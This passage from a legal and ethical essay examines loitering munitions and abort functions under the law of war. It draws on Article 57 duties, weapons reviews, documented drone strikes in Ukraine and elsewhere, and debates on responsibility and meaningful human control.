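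The reliability of the link matters as much. If the company lost the video on its last three flights, the commander can't count on being able to abort, and the two weapons pose nearly the same risk to civilians. A munition that broke off its attack when it lost the link would still be safer for civilians, but the truck might survive. The commander therefore can't compare the weapons without knowing what the munition does when it loses the link.

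The warheads might also differ, and a missile with a small blast could be safer than a recallable munition with a large one. Or the company might have only one recallable munition left and expect to need it that afternoon against a vehicle beside a market. The ICRC's list expressly allows that reason.

The commander can also change the time of the attack. Quéguiner treats timing as a precaution in its own right and cites American forces in Iraq in 2003, who tried to bomb urban areas at night, when people had left the streets. A Javelin fired at night may therefore endanger fewer people than a Switchblade used at noon.

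The legality of the commander's choice depends on what the commander knew or could feasibly have found out beforehand. Whether a passer-by is killed does not prove that the missile was the right or wrong choice.

### What the law expects of an operator with a camera

An operator who can see the target and stop the attack has duties that a gunner no longer has after firing. Quéguiner reads the duty to cancel as binding each soldier personally, so anyone who learns during an operation of a fact that the planners did not know, and that would make the attack unlawful, must cancel or pause it. He gives the example of a pilot in NATO's 1999 air campaign who noticed a church nearby after beginning an attack on a radar, and steered the weapon away to explode in woods.

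National rules put the duty in similar terms. Under the Canadian Armed Forces' *Rules of Combat*, soldiers must cancel or suspend an attack if they become aware that the target is protected, and must not attack if they are in doubt. The Swedish aid organisation Diakonia adds that forces can't rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must account for changes on the ground. An operator who sees civilians on the screen therefore can't disregard them because that morning's reconnaissance found none.

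*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal, who described an expectation that the human at the end of the chain "makes the last assessment" of proportionality. That may be too much to ask of an operator with a tablet in a trench, who can see who is near a truck but may not know why the truck matters. Quéguiner discusses an order to destroy every bridge over a river to stop an advancing army. The crew assigned to one bridge might think destroying it is not worth the civilian harm, even though the operation as a whole is proportionate.

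He still rejects the conclusion that crews should simply trust the plan. If a tank driver sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge, the driver must at least suspend the attack so that they can leave, or ask for confirmation of the order. So the duty is clearest when the operator sees something simple that the planners probably missed, such as a crowd or a red cross on the roof.

Loitering helps because an operator can suspend an attack without abandoning it. An operator who is unsure can break off the attack, keep the munition circling while asking a superior, and resume if the superior approves. A Javelin gunner can pause to ask only before firing. Once a loitering munition is in its final dive, there is no time to ask, so an operator with real doubts should resolve them while it is still circling.

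The words "becomes apparent" also limit the duty. During the negotiations, Brazil understood them to mean "becoming aware". On that reading, the duty to cancel doesn't cover an operator who honestly failed to notice a person four pixels high, or who noticed too late to act, which was the point in dispute over the first bomb at Grdelica. But operators can't avoid responsibility by choosing not to look. Someone who picks a target from live video is deciding on an attack, so they must do everything feasible to verify the target and take constant care throughout the flight. Whether a careless operator also commits a crime is a separate question.

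A camera and an abort function increase what the law requires of an army, because they make more precautions feasible. An army might respond by preferring weapons without cameras, whose users have fewer responsibilities after launch. Quéguiner considers a similar fear, that a duty to use precise weapons would discourage armies from developing them, and replies that the benefits of these weapons are mainly military. Cameras' benefits are also mainly military, since they help an operator find and hit the target. And if an army already has both kinds of weapon, it would fail to take a feasible precaution if it chose the one without a camera to avoid responsibility.

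### Tighter limits for weapons that nobody can recall

If nobody can intervene after launch, the attacker has to complete every precaution beforehand, and the conclusions have to remain true until impact. That is manageable for a missile that flies for 12 seconds but much harder for a weapon that searches for hours. A Harpy can search for two and a half hours. On the quiet street, with an average of one arrival an hour, there is a 92 per cent chance that someone will come along within that time of the last check.

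The size of the area matters in the same way. In an article for the ICRC's blog, Bode and Watts write that current loitering munitions designed to attack people have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres and can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours. They stress that the precise target is unclear at launch. A munition with a range of 5 kilometres can reach an area of about 79 square kilometres, and one with a range of 50 kilometres can reach about 7,850. Most of these munitions have an operator who checks each target before the strike. Without an operator, the commander would have to know enough about the whole area to predict the effects of a strike anywhere in it.

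Article 57 sets no maximum search time or area, but its general duties limit both. A commander who can't verify targets or estimate civilian harm across 7,850 square kilometres for six hours must shrink the area, shorten the search or use another weapon. The acceptable time and area depend on the surroundings. A long search for warships in an empty stretch of sea may be acceptable where a ten-minute search over a town would not be. Some states want a new treaty to limit search time and area explicitly.

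An abort function can justify a wider search, but only if someone is watching and the link is likely to hold. If the commander expects jamming, it is prudent to set the limits as if the weapon could not be aborted.

Article 57 doesn't specify who has to cancel an attack, and some military lawyers argue that the rules on precautions do not require human judgement in targeting. In principle, software that recognised a civilian and turned the weapon away could carry out part of the duty. But it would guard only against the changes its designers had foreseen. The Harpy, for example, breaks off its attack if the target radar stops transmitting, but not if a convoy is passing.

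### What a weapons review should ask

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The ICRC describes the wider responsibility as ensuring that armies can use new weapons in compliance with the law of war. It is less settled whether customary law requires states outside the Protocol to review new weapons, though the United States does so under its own policy.

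A weapon does not fail a review merely because nobody can recall it, or the Javelin would fail. But "some circumstances" is a broad phrase, and a weapon that is lawful against a tank in open country may be unlawful in a town if its operators can't stop it there. A useful review would therefore test the abort function and the lost-link behaviour, and not just record that they exist. It should ask:

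- How many seconds pass between a change in front of the camera and the weapon's turn, at each speed and dive angle, when ordinary soldiers rather than the maker's pilots are operating it?
- How does that figure change with two or three weapons per operator, or with a weak signal?
- What does the weapon do if it loses only the video, or only the command channel, and how long does it wait before treating the link as lost?
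- Can it then switch to a different target, and does it have any limit of time or distance?
- Where does the warhead end up after an abort, and could it still explode?
- Who can change these settings in the field, and does the weapon keep a record of the change?

The reviewers can then attach conditions to their approval. They might allow a munition with target lock to be used anywhere while its link works, but forbid its use in towns under heavy jamming unless the crew has set it to break off the attack. The manual and the training course must include these conditions, because a commander choosing between two weapons has no time to read a legal opinion.

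Software updates make legal review harder. Scaleout's chief executive has proposed releasing several new versions of a drone's recognition model within a day, and no legal office could review each one from scratch. One workable rule would let routine retraining go ahead within tested limits but require a new review whenever an update changes what the weapon may select, how long it pursues a target or what it does without a link. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a state followed such a rule, since Article 36 leaves reviews to each state and does not require it to publish them.

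## Do weapons that can be aborted spare civilians in practice?

Weapons that can be aborted do sometimes spare civilians. Operators have called off attacks when civilians appeared, but no armed force appears to publish the figures outsiders would need to estimate how often this happens or how many lives it saves. The best-documented cases from Ukraine suggest that the ability to abort matters less than what the weapon's users are trying to hit.

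### What would count as evidence

Researchers would need to know how many times civilians came into view after launch, how often the operator then called off the attack, and whom the weapon hurt when the attack went ahead. They would need comparable information for weapons that nobody can call off, such as Javelins or artillery shells, used against similar targets in similar places. If commanders save their abort-capable weapons for crowded streets, those weapons might harm more civilians per strike than shells fired at open fields, even if they would harm fewer than shells fired at the same streets.

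The sample would not have to be enormous. In the earlier example of a truck on a busy street, a passer-by appeared too late for anyone to stop the strike in 11 per cent of Javelin attacks and 4 per cent of Switchblade attacks. To detect a difference that large at the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect), researchers would need about 220 comparable strikes with each weapon. On the quiet street, where the figures were 0.4 and 0.1 per cent, they would need about 4,300. One Ukrainian unit launched 800 midrange drones in a month, so armies carry out enough strikes for such a study, but outsiders don't have the records.

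Even a complete count of aborted strikes would overstate the number of people saved, because operators may launch in doubtful conditions if they expect to be able to abort. Suppose operators call off ten attacks because civilians appear. If a gunner with a fire-and-forget missile such as the Javelin would have refused to fire in six of those cases, the abort function made a difference in only four. Even in those four, the operators might have attacked the same target again ten minutes later, with the civilians still nearby.

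### Videos of aborted strikes

The public mostly gets video instead of records. The Israeli military, for example, has published clips from Gaza in which crews call off or divert strikes after civilians come into view. These clips generally show missiles and bombs from aircraft, so they are only indirect evidence about loitering munitions. But they show that a person watching live video can stop an attack in time and sometimes chooses to, as did the pilot who steered a weapon away from a church in NATO's 1999 air campaign.

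Published clips of aborted attacks can't show how often crews call off an attack when civilians appear, because armed forces choose which clips to publish. One army might see civilians appear during 20 attacks and call off 18 of them, while another sees civilians appear during 1,000 attacks and calls off ten. Each could publish ten clips and look equally careful, although the first aborted 90 per cent of those attacks and the second 1 per cent. More clips wouldn't help unless the army also disclosed the attacks that went ahead. A short clip also may not prove why the crew broke off, since they might have lost sight of the target or noticed a technical fault.

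Manufacturers' claims are no substitute for evidence from actual strikes. Bode and Watts report that Elbit Systems, the Israeli maker of the SkyStriker loitering munition, has said operators can abort a strike up to two seconds before impact. Under the delays assumed earlier, sending the command and turning the weapon take a total of 2.3 seconds, slightly more than Elbit's figure. The claim may well be true of the aircraft, but it can't include the time an operator needs to notice a child on screen and decide to stop.

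### Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine

The most detailed public study of how armies have used loitering munitions, by Bode and Watts, covers three wars, with information up to January 2023. It draws on news reports, manufacturers' material and footage posted online. Bode and Watts examined human control and use in populated areas, so their findings help show where civilians were at risk, but not how many were spared because an attack was called off.

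Researchers found no sign that anyone used loitering munitions in populated areas in Libya. Debate about Libya has focused on whether the Kargu-2 selected its own targets. A photograph from April 2020 appeared to show a Polish Warmate, but nobody has established who operated it, and one defence magazine suspected that it was damaged before use.

Azerbaijan used loitering munitions heavily against Armenian forces in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. It had bought an estimated 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers, all of which their makers describe as having a human in the loop. After breaking the Armenian air defences, it also used them against artillery, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. The fighting reached towns, but Bode and Watts could not determine whether Azerbaijan used loitering munitions there. Open-source records of destroyed vehicles often don't identify the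 weapon that hit them, so they can't be used to compare weapons.

Operators can find it hard to judge a target from video. In an earlier strike in the same territory, in April 2016, an Azerbaijani Harop hit a bus and killed seven people, according to Armenia's defence ministry. The ministry itself described the dead as military volunteers, so they were not civilians. But a bus full of volunteers looks much like any other bus from above, and being able to abort would have been little help to an operator who couldn't tell them apart.

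Ukraine is the only one of the three wars in which Bode and Watts found loitering munitions used in populated areas. On 12 March 2022, a Russian KUB carrying a kilogram of explosive and metal ball bearings came down on a tall building in Podil, a historic district of Kyiv full of churches, museums and flats, and set the roof on fire. Other KUBs fell in the city without exploding. A crew can give the KUB coordinates or load an image of the kind of target to look for. When it uses an image, it is unclear whether anyone checks the match before the weapon strikes. The public therefore doesn't know whether an operator could have called off the Podil attack, the clearest case of use among civilians.

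The use of loitering munitions in cities will probably increase, since manufacturers design them for it. Of the 24 models that Bode and Watts catalogued, 14 can carry a fragmentation warhead for attacking people, and the makers of several, including the Rotem L and the Harop, advertise them for urban fighting. An American special forces soldier recommended the Switchblade for urban warfare, saying it can be very precise and avoid collateral damage. Bode and Watts reply that sensors and operators are more likely to make mistakes in places as complicated as cities. Both could be right, since a loitering munition may be safer than a mortar on the same street but also be used on streets where nobody would have fired a mortar.

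### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. It was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft that Russia produces in large numbers. Kramer (2026) investigated the strike for the New York Times and reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that no human was piloting the drone. Operators had sent it to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, onboard software chose the aim point, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise.

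The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way to the tanks, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

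Ukrainian officers, drone experts and a forensic team supplied the evidence that the drone was autonomous. They found no antenna through which an operator could have controlled it, and it had been flying in a group of about six drones, none of which was transmitting radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody was steering it by radio, but it doesn't show that the drone chose its own aim point. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă”*, a Romanian account of the investigation, points out that a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route.

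Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. The module held images of the terrain, which allowed the drone to follow landmarks, so a drone might need the computer for navigation alone. This weakens Antena 3's argument that a drone on a programmed route would not need one.

The code is the strongest evidence. The module was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials say they could read which types of object the drone had been trained to attack, including propane tanks. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* also treats the code as evidence for what the missing antenna left unexplained.

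Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were Jetson Orins. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The reading of the code depends on officials of a country at war with Russia. Still, the drone probably did choose its own aim point, because the officials' account is coherent and Meduza reports that Ukraine had found similar wreckage, with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna, before the July attack.

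An abort link might have saved these three people, because the drone that killed them hit an apartment block, which is much easier to see on a screen than a person. If the Molniya was flying at 25 metres a second, an operator with the delays assumed earlier would have had to react while the wall was still at least 130 metres away. An operator watching the approach could plausibly have done that. But the link would have had to keep working low over the city despite buildings and jamming, and the drone would still have had to come down somewhere with its warhead.

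People had sent the drone to a petrol station, and a link to an operator would not have changed that choice of target. An operator who saw the building in time might have steered round it and hit the propane tanks, where an explosion could have killed more people. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian objects such as petrol pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. A petrol station can become a lawful target if it supplies an army, but none of the accounts suggests that this one did.

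Ukraine has tested its own autonomous system in occupied Crimea. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until shortly before the investigation appeared, said it attacked fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians. He had an interest in saying so, and a few tests without civilian deaths could be luck. But if he is right, the difference between Crimea and Zaporizhzhia may be due more to where each army sent its drones than to whether anyone could call them off.

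### Kherson, where the operators could see

In Kherson, Russian drone operators had live video and full control, and they used both to kill civilians. The fullest account is *They are hunting us* (2025), by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. The commission interviewed 91 people from the area, examined more than 300 videos of attacks and worked out the exact location of 124 of them. It found that since July 2024 the operators had systematically attacked people across the Dnipro from them, in Kherson city and 16 other localities.

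The victims were walking, cycling, waiting for buses or driving to work. Most of the attacks happened in daylight, and the commission identified no soldiers or military equipment at the scene of the incidents it investigated. It concluded from the drones' own footage that the operators could see that their targets were civilians and attacked them on purpose. It classed the attacks as war crimes and the killings as murder, a crime against humanity.

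Most of these drones were commercial quadcopters rather than loitering munitions. Many were made by the Chinese company DJI, and Russian forces had modified them to drop explosives and fly back for another load. Operators only occasionally used drones that explode on impact. This makes the evidence a better test of whether the ability to abort spares civilians, because the operator of a hovering quadcopter has far more control than someone watching a munition dive. Before the release, the operator doesn't have to worry about closing distance and can spare the person below by doing nothing.

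Some operators used the extra time to do more harm. The commission describes cases in which operators waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping the explosive, which probably made the blast deadlier. A 33-year-old man hid under a tree when he saw a drone following him. It stopped above him, and he jumped aside just before the explosive fell, but he still suffered five serious leg injuries. Loitering helps an operator who is hunting civilians in much the same way that it helps a careful operator who is unsure about a target.

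An abort therefore depends on the operator's willingness as well as on time and a working link:

*chance of sparing a civilian = chance of seeing them in time × chance that the link works × chance that the operator chooses to stop*

Suppose the first two chances are 80 per cent each. A conscientious operator who stops the attack 95 per cent of the time would spare about 61 per cent of the civilians who appear. An operator who is looking for civilians to kill would spare none of them, and a better camera would make them easier to find.

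Russia did not answer the commission's questions. It has accused Ukraine of similar attacks in Kherson Province, but the commission could not corroborate this because Russia gave it no access or information. Like the footage from Gaza, the videos are a selection, but they are biased the opposite way. They came from Telegram channels linked to Russian units, which posted the attacks with music and threats and had no reason to post footage of an operator calling off an attack. The findings prove a pattern of deliberate attacks, but not what share of Russian operators took part or how often others held back.

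In September 2025 the commission reported similar attacks over a wider area, along more than 300 kilometres of the river (UN Ukraine, *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure*, 2025). A further report that year drew on 247 incidents with confirmed locations and 226 interviews, and added forcible transfer of the population to the list of crimes against humanity (Euromaidan Press, 2025). These findings applied to short-range drones, not long-range ones. Human Rights Watch also investigated the attacks in Kherson and found that they had spread fear and driven residents away from the front.

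### Fewer casualties per strike, but more strikes

Supporters of precise weapons can accept what happened in Kherson and still argue that such weapons reduce harm when soldiers try to obey the law. Kramer reports that some experts go further and argue that armies should be required to put AI in their weapons. A drone that examines a target before striking may make mistakes, but an ordinary shell or unguided bomb cannot check what is below as it falls.

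Critics reply that cheap weapons encourage armies to attack more often. Drone Wars UK quotes Dominic Cummings, a former chief adviser to a British prime minister, describing a loitering munition as a suicide drone "so cheap you don't care". If a new weapon halves the average civilian harm per strike but leads an army to strike three times as often, total civilian harm rises by 50 per cent.

Casualty figures from Kherson Province and Zaporizhzhia allow a rough comparison of drones and glide bombs. In August 2024 the governor of Kherson Province counted about 3,300 drone attacks over the previous 30 days, which killed seven people and injured 112, or one casualty for every 28 attacks. Two years later, Russian aircraft dropped eight glide bombs on residential districts of Zaporizhzhia within 90 minutes, killing one person and wounding dozens, according to *Russia blasts Zaporizhzhia with glide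 bombs while Ukrainian drones kill 9* (Novikov, 2026). If "dozens" means at least 24, each bomb killed or wounded about three people, more than 80 times the figure for a drone attack in Kherson. But there were about 110 drone attacks a day, and over the month they killed or wounded as many people as roughly 38 such bombs would have.

This comparison is not a fair test of either argument. The governor's count includes every drone attack, whatever its target, while a bombing that hurts nobody is less likely to make international news. Most of the gap is probably because the quadcopters carried small explosives and the aircraft dropped powerful bombs. The figures support the claim that small warheads injure fewer people per attack, but they aren't evidence that operators spared anyone by holding back. Many operators in Kherson plainly did not hold back.

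Total civilian harm depends mostly on whether the new weapon replaces a more destructive one or adds an attack that would not otherwise have happened. If an army destroys a depot in a town with a small drone instead of a glide bomb, the people next door are almost certainly safer, and safer still if an operator can call off the drone. But no air force would use a glide bomb to attack a woman walking her dog, as one victim in Kherson was doing when two drones found her. Attacks like that became practical because the drones were cheap, accurate and reusable.

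Casualties in Kherson grew as the attacks continued. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones in two districts of the province between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. That is roughly 170 casualties a month, compared with 119 in the governor's 30-day count for the whole province. The commission found that the attacks became more frequent and widespread in autumn 2024, which would explain much of the increase. Without a count of attacks for the later months, we can't tell whether each attack also became more dangerous.

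## Who is responsible when an attack is not, or cannot be, called off?

The drone operators in Kherson saw civilians, could have spared them and attacked anyway, so there is little doubt that they were to blame. Responsibility is harder to assign when an operator tried to spare people and failed, or when nobody could have stopped the weapon. Someone is usually still responsible, but often for an earlier decision, such as launching the weapon near a busy road or giving one operator too many aircraft to watch. Criminal law covers only some of these decisions.

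### Operator, commander, state and manufacturer

States and individuals are responsible for violations under separate rules. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, that a state is responsible for any breach of the law of war by its agents. Individuals face prosecution only for certain serious violations.

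| Who | What a court would need to find | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Intent to attack civilians, or knowledge that the harm would be excessive | Sees civilians in time to stop and carries on |
| Commander | The same for the commander's own orders; for crimes by subordinates, control over them and a failure to act on what the commander knew or should have known | Ignores reports that a crew is hunting civilians |
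| State | A breach of the law of war by its forces, usually without proof of a guilty mind | Its forces skip a feasible check before launch |
| Manufacturer | For a crime, knowing participation in it; for damages, usually a defect that caused the harm | Sells a weapon that it knows sometimes ignores abort commands |

Most failed aborts would involve carelessness or bad luck, which international criminal law hardly covers. Failing to take precautions is not in itself an international crime, and lawyers still dispute whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. A reckless operator knows that people may be beside the target and carries on, without wanting to hit them. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo, but the statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires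 intent and knowledge. An operator who never noticed the people would not be guilty under either test, although a national military court might still punish neglect of duty.

The rule on subordinates' crimes applies poorly to autonomous weapons, because a weapon is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. If software steers a munition into a civilian car and no human has committed a crime, there is no crime for the commander to have prevented or punished. A prosecutor would have to rely on the commander's own decision to use the weapon there. Bo and colleagues add that many people may be involved in developing and using such a weapon, which makes it unclear when the commander alone is responsible.

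A claim against the state avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't depend on convicting anyone. But the claimant still has to show a breach, and an honest mistake made after every feasible check may not count as one. States also have a duty to prevent and suppress violations. In a 2023 post for the ICRC, the SIPRI researchers call the neglect of that duty a major gap in the debate on autonomous weapons.

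Manufacturers are the hardest to hold responsible. It is unsettled when a developer's work would amount to participation in a war crime, and civil claims are also difficult. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A company that built exactly the abort function the Army ordered could therefore escape liability even if the function was nearly useless, but it would lose this defence if it hid a fault.

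### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argues that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft is working properly and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who acted on the same reasons would face a war crimes charge.

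Sparrow considers whether to blame the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. Even if they didn't, a machine that learns from experience can make choices they neither predicted nor controlled, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer ordered the mission, but if the machine chooses its own targets, the officer would be punished for a choice the machine made. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that people would take seriously.

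He compares such machines to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders don't fully control them, but are too immature to bear the blame themselves. An army can still hold the officer responsible, but doing so treats the officer unjustly.

This matters to Sparrow because he thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He regards that as the minimum respect owed to an enemy, and says grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that in some accidents nobody is at fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

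A fire-and-forget missile passes this test easily, so the lack of an abort function doesn't create a responsibility gap. The Javelin gunner chose the vehicle and knew that nobody could recall the missile, so the gunner is answerable for firing it. If the vehicle's crew surrender while the missile is in the air, their deaths may be nobody's fault, but Sparrow allows for accidents of this kind. He says that fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons.

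### When software picks the target

A Harpy picks which radar to attack, so its crew are responsible for the decision to attack any matching radar in the area rather than for the choice of a particular one. They can be asked why they believed that any such radar would be a lawful target, and whether they had checked what else was there.

By Sparrow's reasoning, someone is still to blame in this case. He says that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that its user can't always predict what it will hit, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the officer accepts the risk that it may go astray. He sees a responsibility gap only when a machine acts on its own goals and beliefs. The Harpy and the drone in the Swedish demonstration only apply target lists and priorities that people have set. Weapons that planned their own missions and learned from them would come closer to the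 machines he describes.

A narrower legal gap already exists. A crew might release a munition to find army trucks, and it might destroy a bakery van instead. If the crew neither meant to hit a civilian vehicle nor knew that the munition would hit one, their decision may have been careless and blameworthy without being a war crime. The state might owe compensation, but nobody would be convicted.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A victim's family would then know who was responsible, and the arrangement would be less unfair to that person because they had consented to it. But accepting responsibility wouldn't give them any more power to prevent a particular strike, and armies might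 come to treat it as a formality.

Sparrow later argued that autonomous weapons also fail to show respect for enemy combatants. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to him, argues that they are no different from accepted weapons in this way. Artillery supports the reply, since a gunner who shells a map square gives no thought to the individual soldiers in it.

### What an abort function adds

An abort function moves the last human decision closer to impact. An investigator can ask a Javelin gunner only about what the gunner knew before firing, but can ask a Harop operator about everything that appeared on the screen until the abort window closed. With an abort function, the duty to cancel an attack under Article 57 falls on someone who can carry it out.

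The ability to call off an attack gives the army a reason to put a particular person in charge of each weapon. Without such a person, the choice of target may result from a planner's map, an engineer's confidence threshold and a commander's time limit, and each of the three can blame the others. An operator on duty can be identified from the shift record.

The video that lets an operator abort an attack can also become evidence against the operator, as it did in Kherson. A loitering munition destroys itself, but the ground station can keep the video it received. A recording can also clear an operator by showing that a child ran into view too late for the operator to abort. Bo and colleagues think digital logs could make it easier to trace conduct back to people, but they warn that opaque AI could make it harder and that the practical effect is not well understood.

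### Three seconds and a poor picture

All this assumes that the operator has real control. Suppose a munition's software has picked out a truck and begun a dive at 25 metres a second, with an operator watching. Three seconds before impact, a woman steps out from behind the truck. A weak signal has reduced the video to 320 pixels across, so with the 20-degree camera assumed earlier, she appears about 21 pixels high on the screen.

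With the delays assumed earlier, the picture reaches the operator after 0.3 seconds. The operator recognises her and decides to abort at 2.8 seconds, but the command would arrive at 3.1 seconds, just after the explosion. Because the weapon also needs two seconds to turn away, the operator would have had to understand the picture and decide within 0.4 seconds of receiving it to save her.

The log may record a working link, an operator on duty and no abort before impact. The army could then truthfully say that a human had supervised the strike, and many people would conclude that the operator had failed.

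*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this pattern in civilian technology. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over an aircraft that had mostly flown itself. They stalled it, and it hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish points out that Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors, and that the controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing.

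She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's original automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later found no basis for charging the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

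Elish doesn't claim that operators in these cases did nothing wrong. Police believed the Uber driver had been streaming a television show. Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and none of her cases involves a weapon. In her counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the blame fell on the manufacturer's software. The accidents came to light slowly, after months of inquiry, and the technicians could not see that the machine was malfunctioning. A strike on civilians is likely to become public at once, and its operator had a screen, so the operator is more likely to be blamed, as the pilots were, than to escape blame, as the technicians did.

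Bode and Watts argue that loitering munitions' use of sensors for targeting makes it less predictable when, where and against whom they will use force, and that this may make human control "more nominal than meaningful". Heavy workload adds to the problem. They cite the Polish manufacturer WB Group, which says one operator can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once in a coordinated attack. Their evidence shows that nominal control is a serious risk but not how common it is, because it comes from public sources. They acknowledge that these sources reveal little about how well operators control the weapons in practice.

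A person can also give a fatal order without much real control. In 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery in Iraq shot down a British Tornado aircraft that the system had mistaken for an anti-radar missile. A human made the final decision to launch, but according to Bode and Huelss (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, the operators lacked the information to doubt the system's output. A Pentagon advisory panel found that the Patriots had too much autonomy.

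The operator watching the truck should not be blamed for what happened in the last three seconds. If the operator had approved the truck as a target half a minute earlier from an equally blurred picture, they would need to explain that approval. The commander would also need to explain the decision to attack beside a road over such a poor link, and the army would need to explain why it counted this arrangement as supervision.

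### Control before launch

If control in the last few seconds is often an illusion, armies might do better to exercise it earlier. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that people can keep meaningful control of a weapon by choosing its warhead, range, search area, operating time and target profile, even if nobody can watch or recall it after launch. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A careful commander would keep it away from construction sites, or send it into farmland only at night, when enemy tanks may be moving but farmers are very unlikely to be at work.

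Wood says that if the weapon still hits a bulldozer, the commander controlled the weapon but not the outcome, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The commander knew the risk, accepted it and remains responsible. Wood adds that a rule requiring direct human control of every individual attack would also prohibit missile defences that armies have used for decades.

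His most original point is that having the final say does not guarantee control. He calls a weapon "will-extending" if it carries out what its user has decided, and a system "will-offloading" if its user merely defers to it. By this standard, an analyst who approves every target a program suggests may have less control than a commander who sets tight limits on a weapon nobody can recall. The Patriot case gives this some support.

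Wood defends such weapons only if users understand the weapons' limits and the weapons don't go on learning in the field. He also assumes that armies act in good faith.

Control before launch depends on a prediction, which may be wrong. If rain may be coming, the farmers might harvest through the night. A scout who sees their machines can radio the commander, who then knows that the prediction was wrong but cannot stop the attack. DiNapoli reports that the ICRC is similarly unsure whether control during development and deployment can make up for having little or none when the weapon selects and attacks its targets.

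Wood can reply that circumstances also change while a bullet or a missile is in flight, but he accepts that precautions must be more extensive as the distance in time and space grows. His argument is therefore strongest for short searches in places where little changes.

The assumption of good faith is also a problem for accountability. Wood thinks there is little point in discussing control if armies ignore all rules. But investigators are needed mainly when someone has broken the rules. A live link can leave them evidence, while a weapon flying alone may not.

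### What makes control meaningful?

Wood attributes the phrase "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36, who used it in 2013 to demand control over individual attacks. States have never agreed on a definition. DiNapoli compares four proposals by Article 36, the ICRC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The table also includes DiNapoli's own proposal and Wood's.

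| Proposal | Must someone be able to intervene after launch? | Other main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICRAC, 2014 | Yes, with a means of rapid abort | Full awareness of the target area; active thought and time to deliberate |
| CNAS, 2015 | No | Informed decisions; enough information to judge legality; a tested weapon and trained operators |
| Article 36, 2016 | Yes, at least potentially | Predictable and transparent technology; accurate information; accountability |
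| ICRC, 2017 | Yes | Predictability; limits on targets, place and time; an operator who understands the weapon and its surroundings |
| DiNapoli, 2026 | Not always | Someone who can understand and shape the outcome |
| Wood, 2026 | No | Competent users who set narrow limits before launch |

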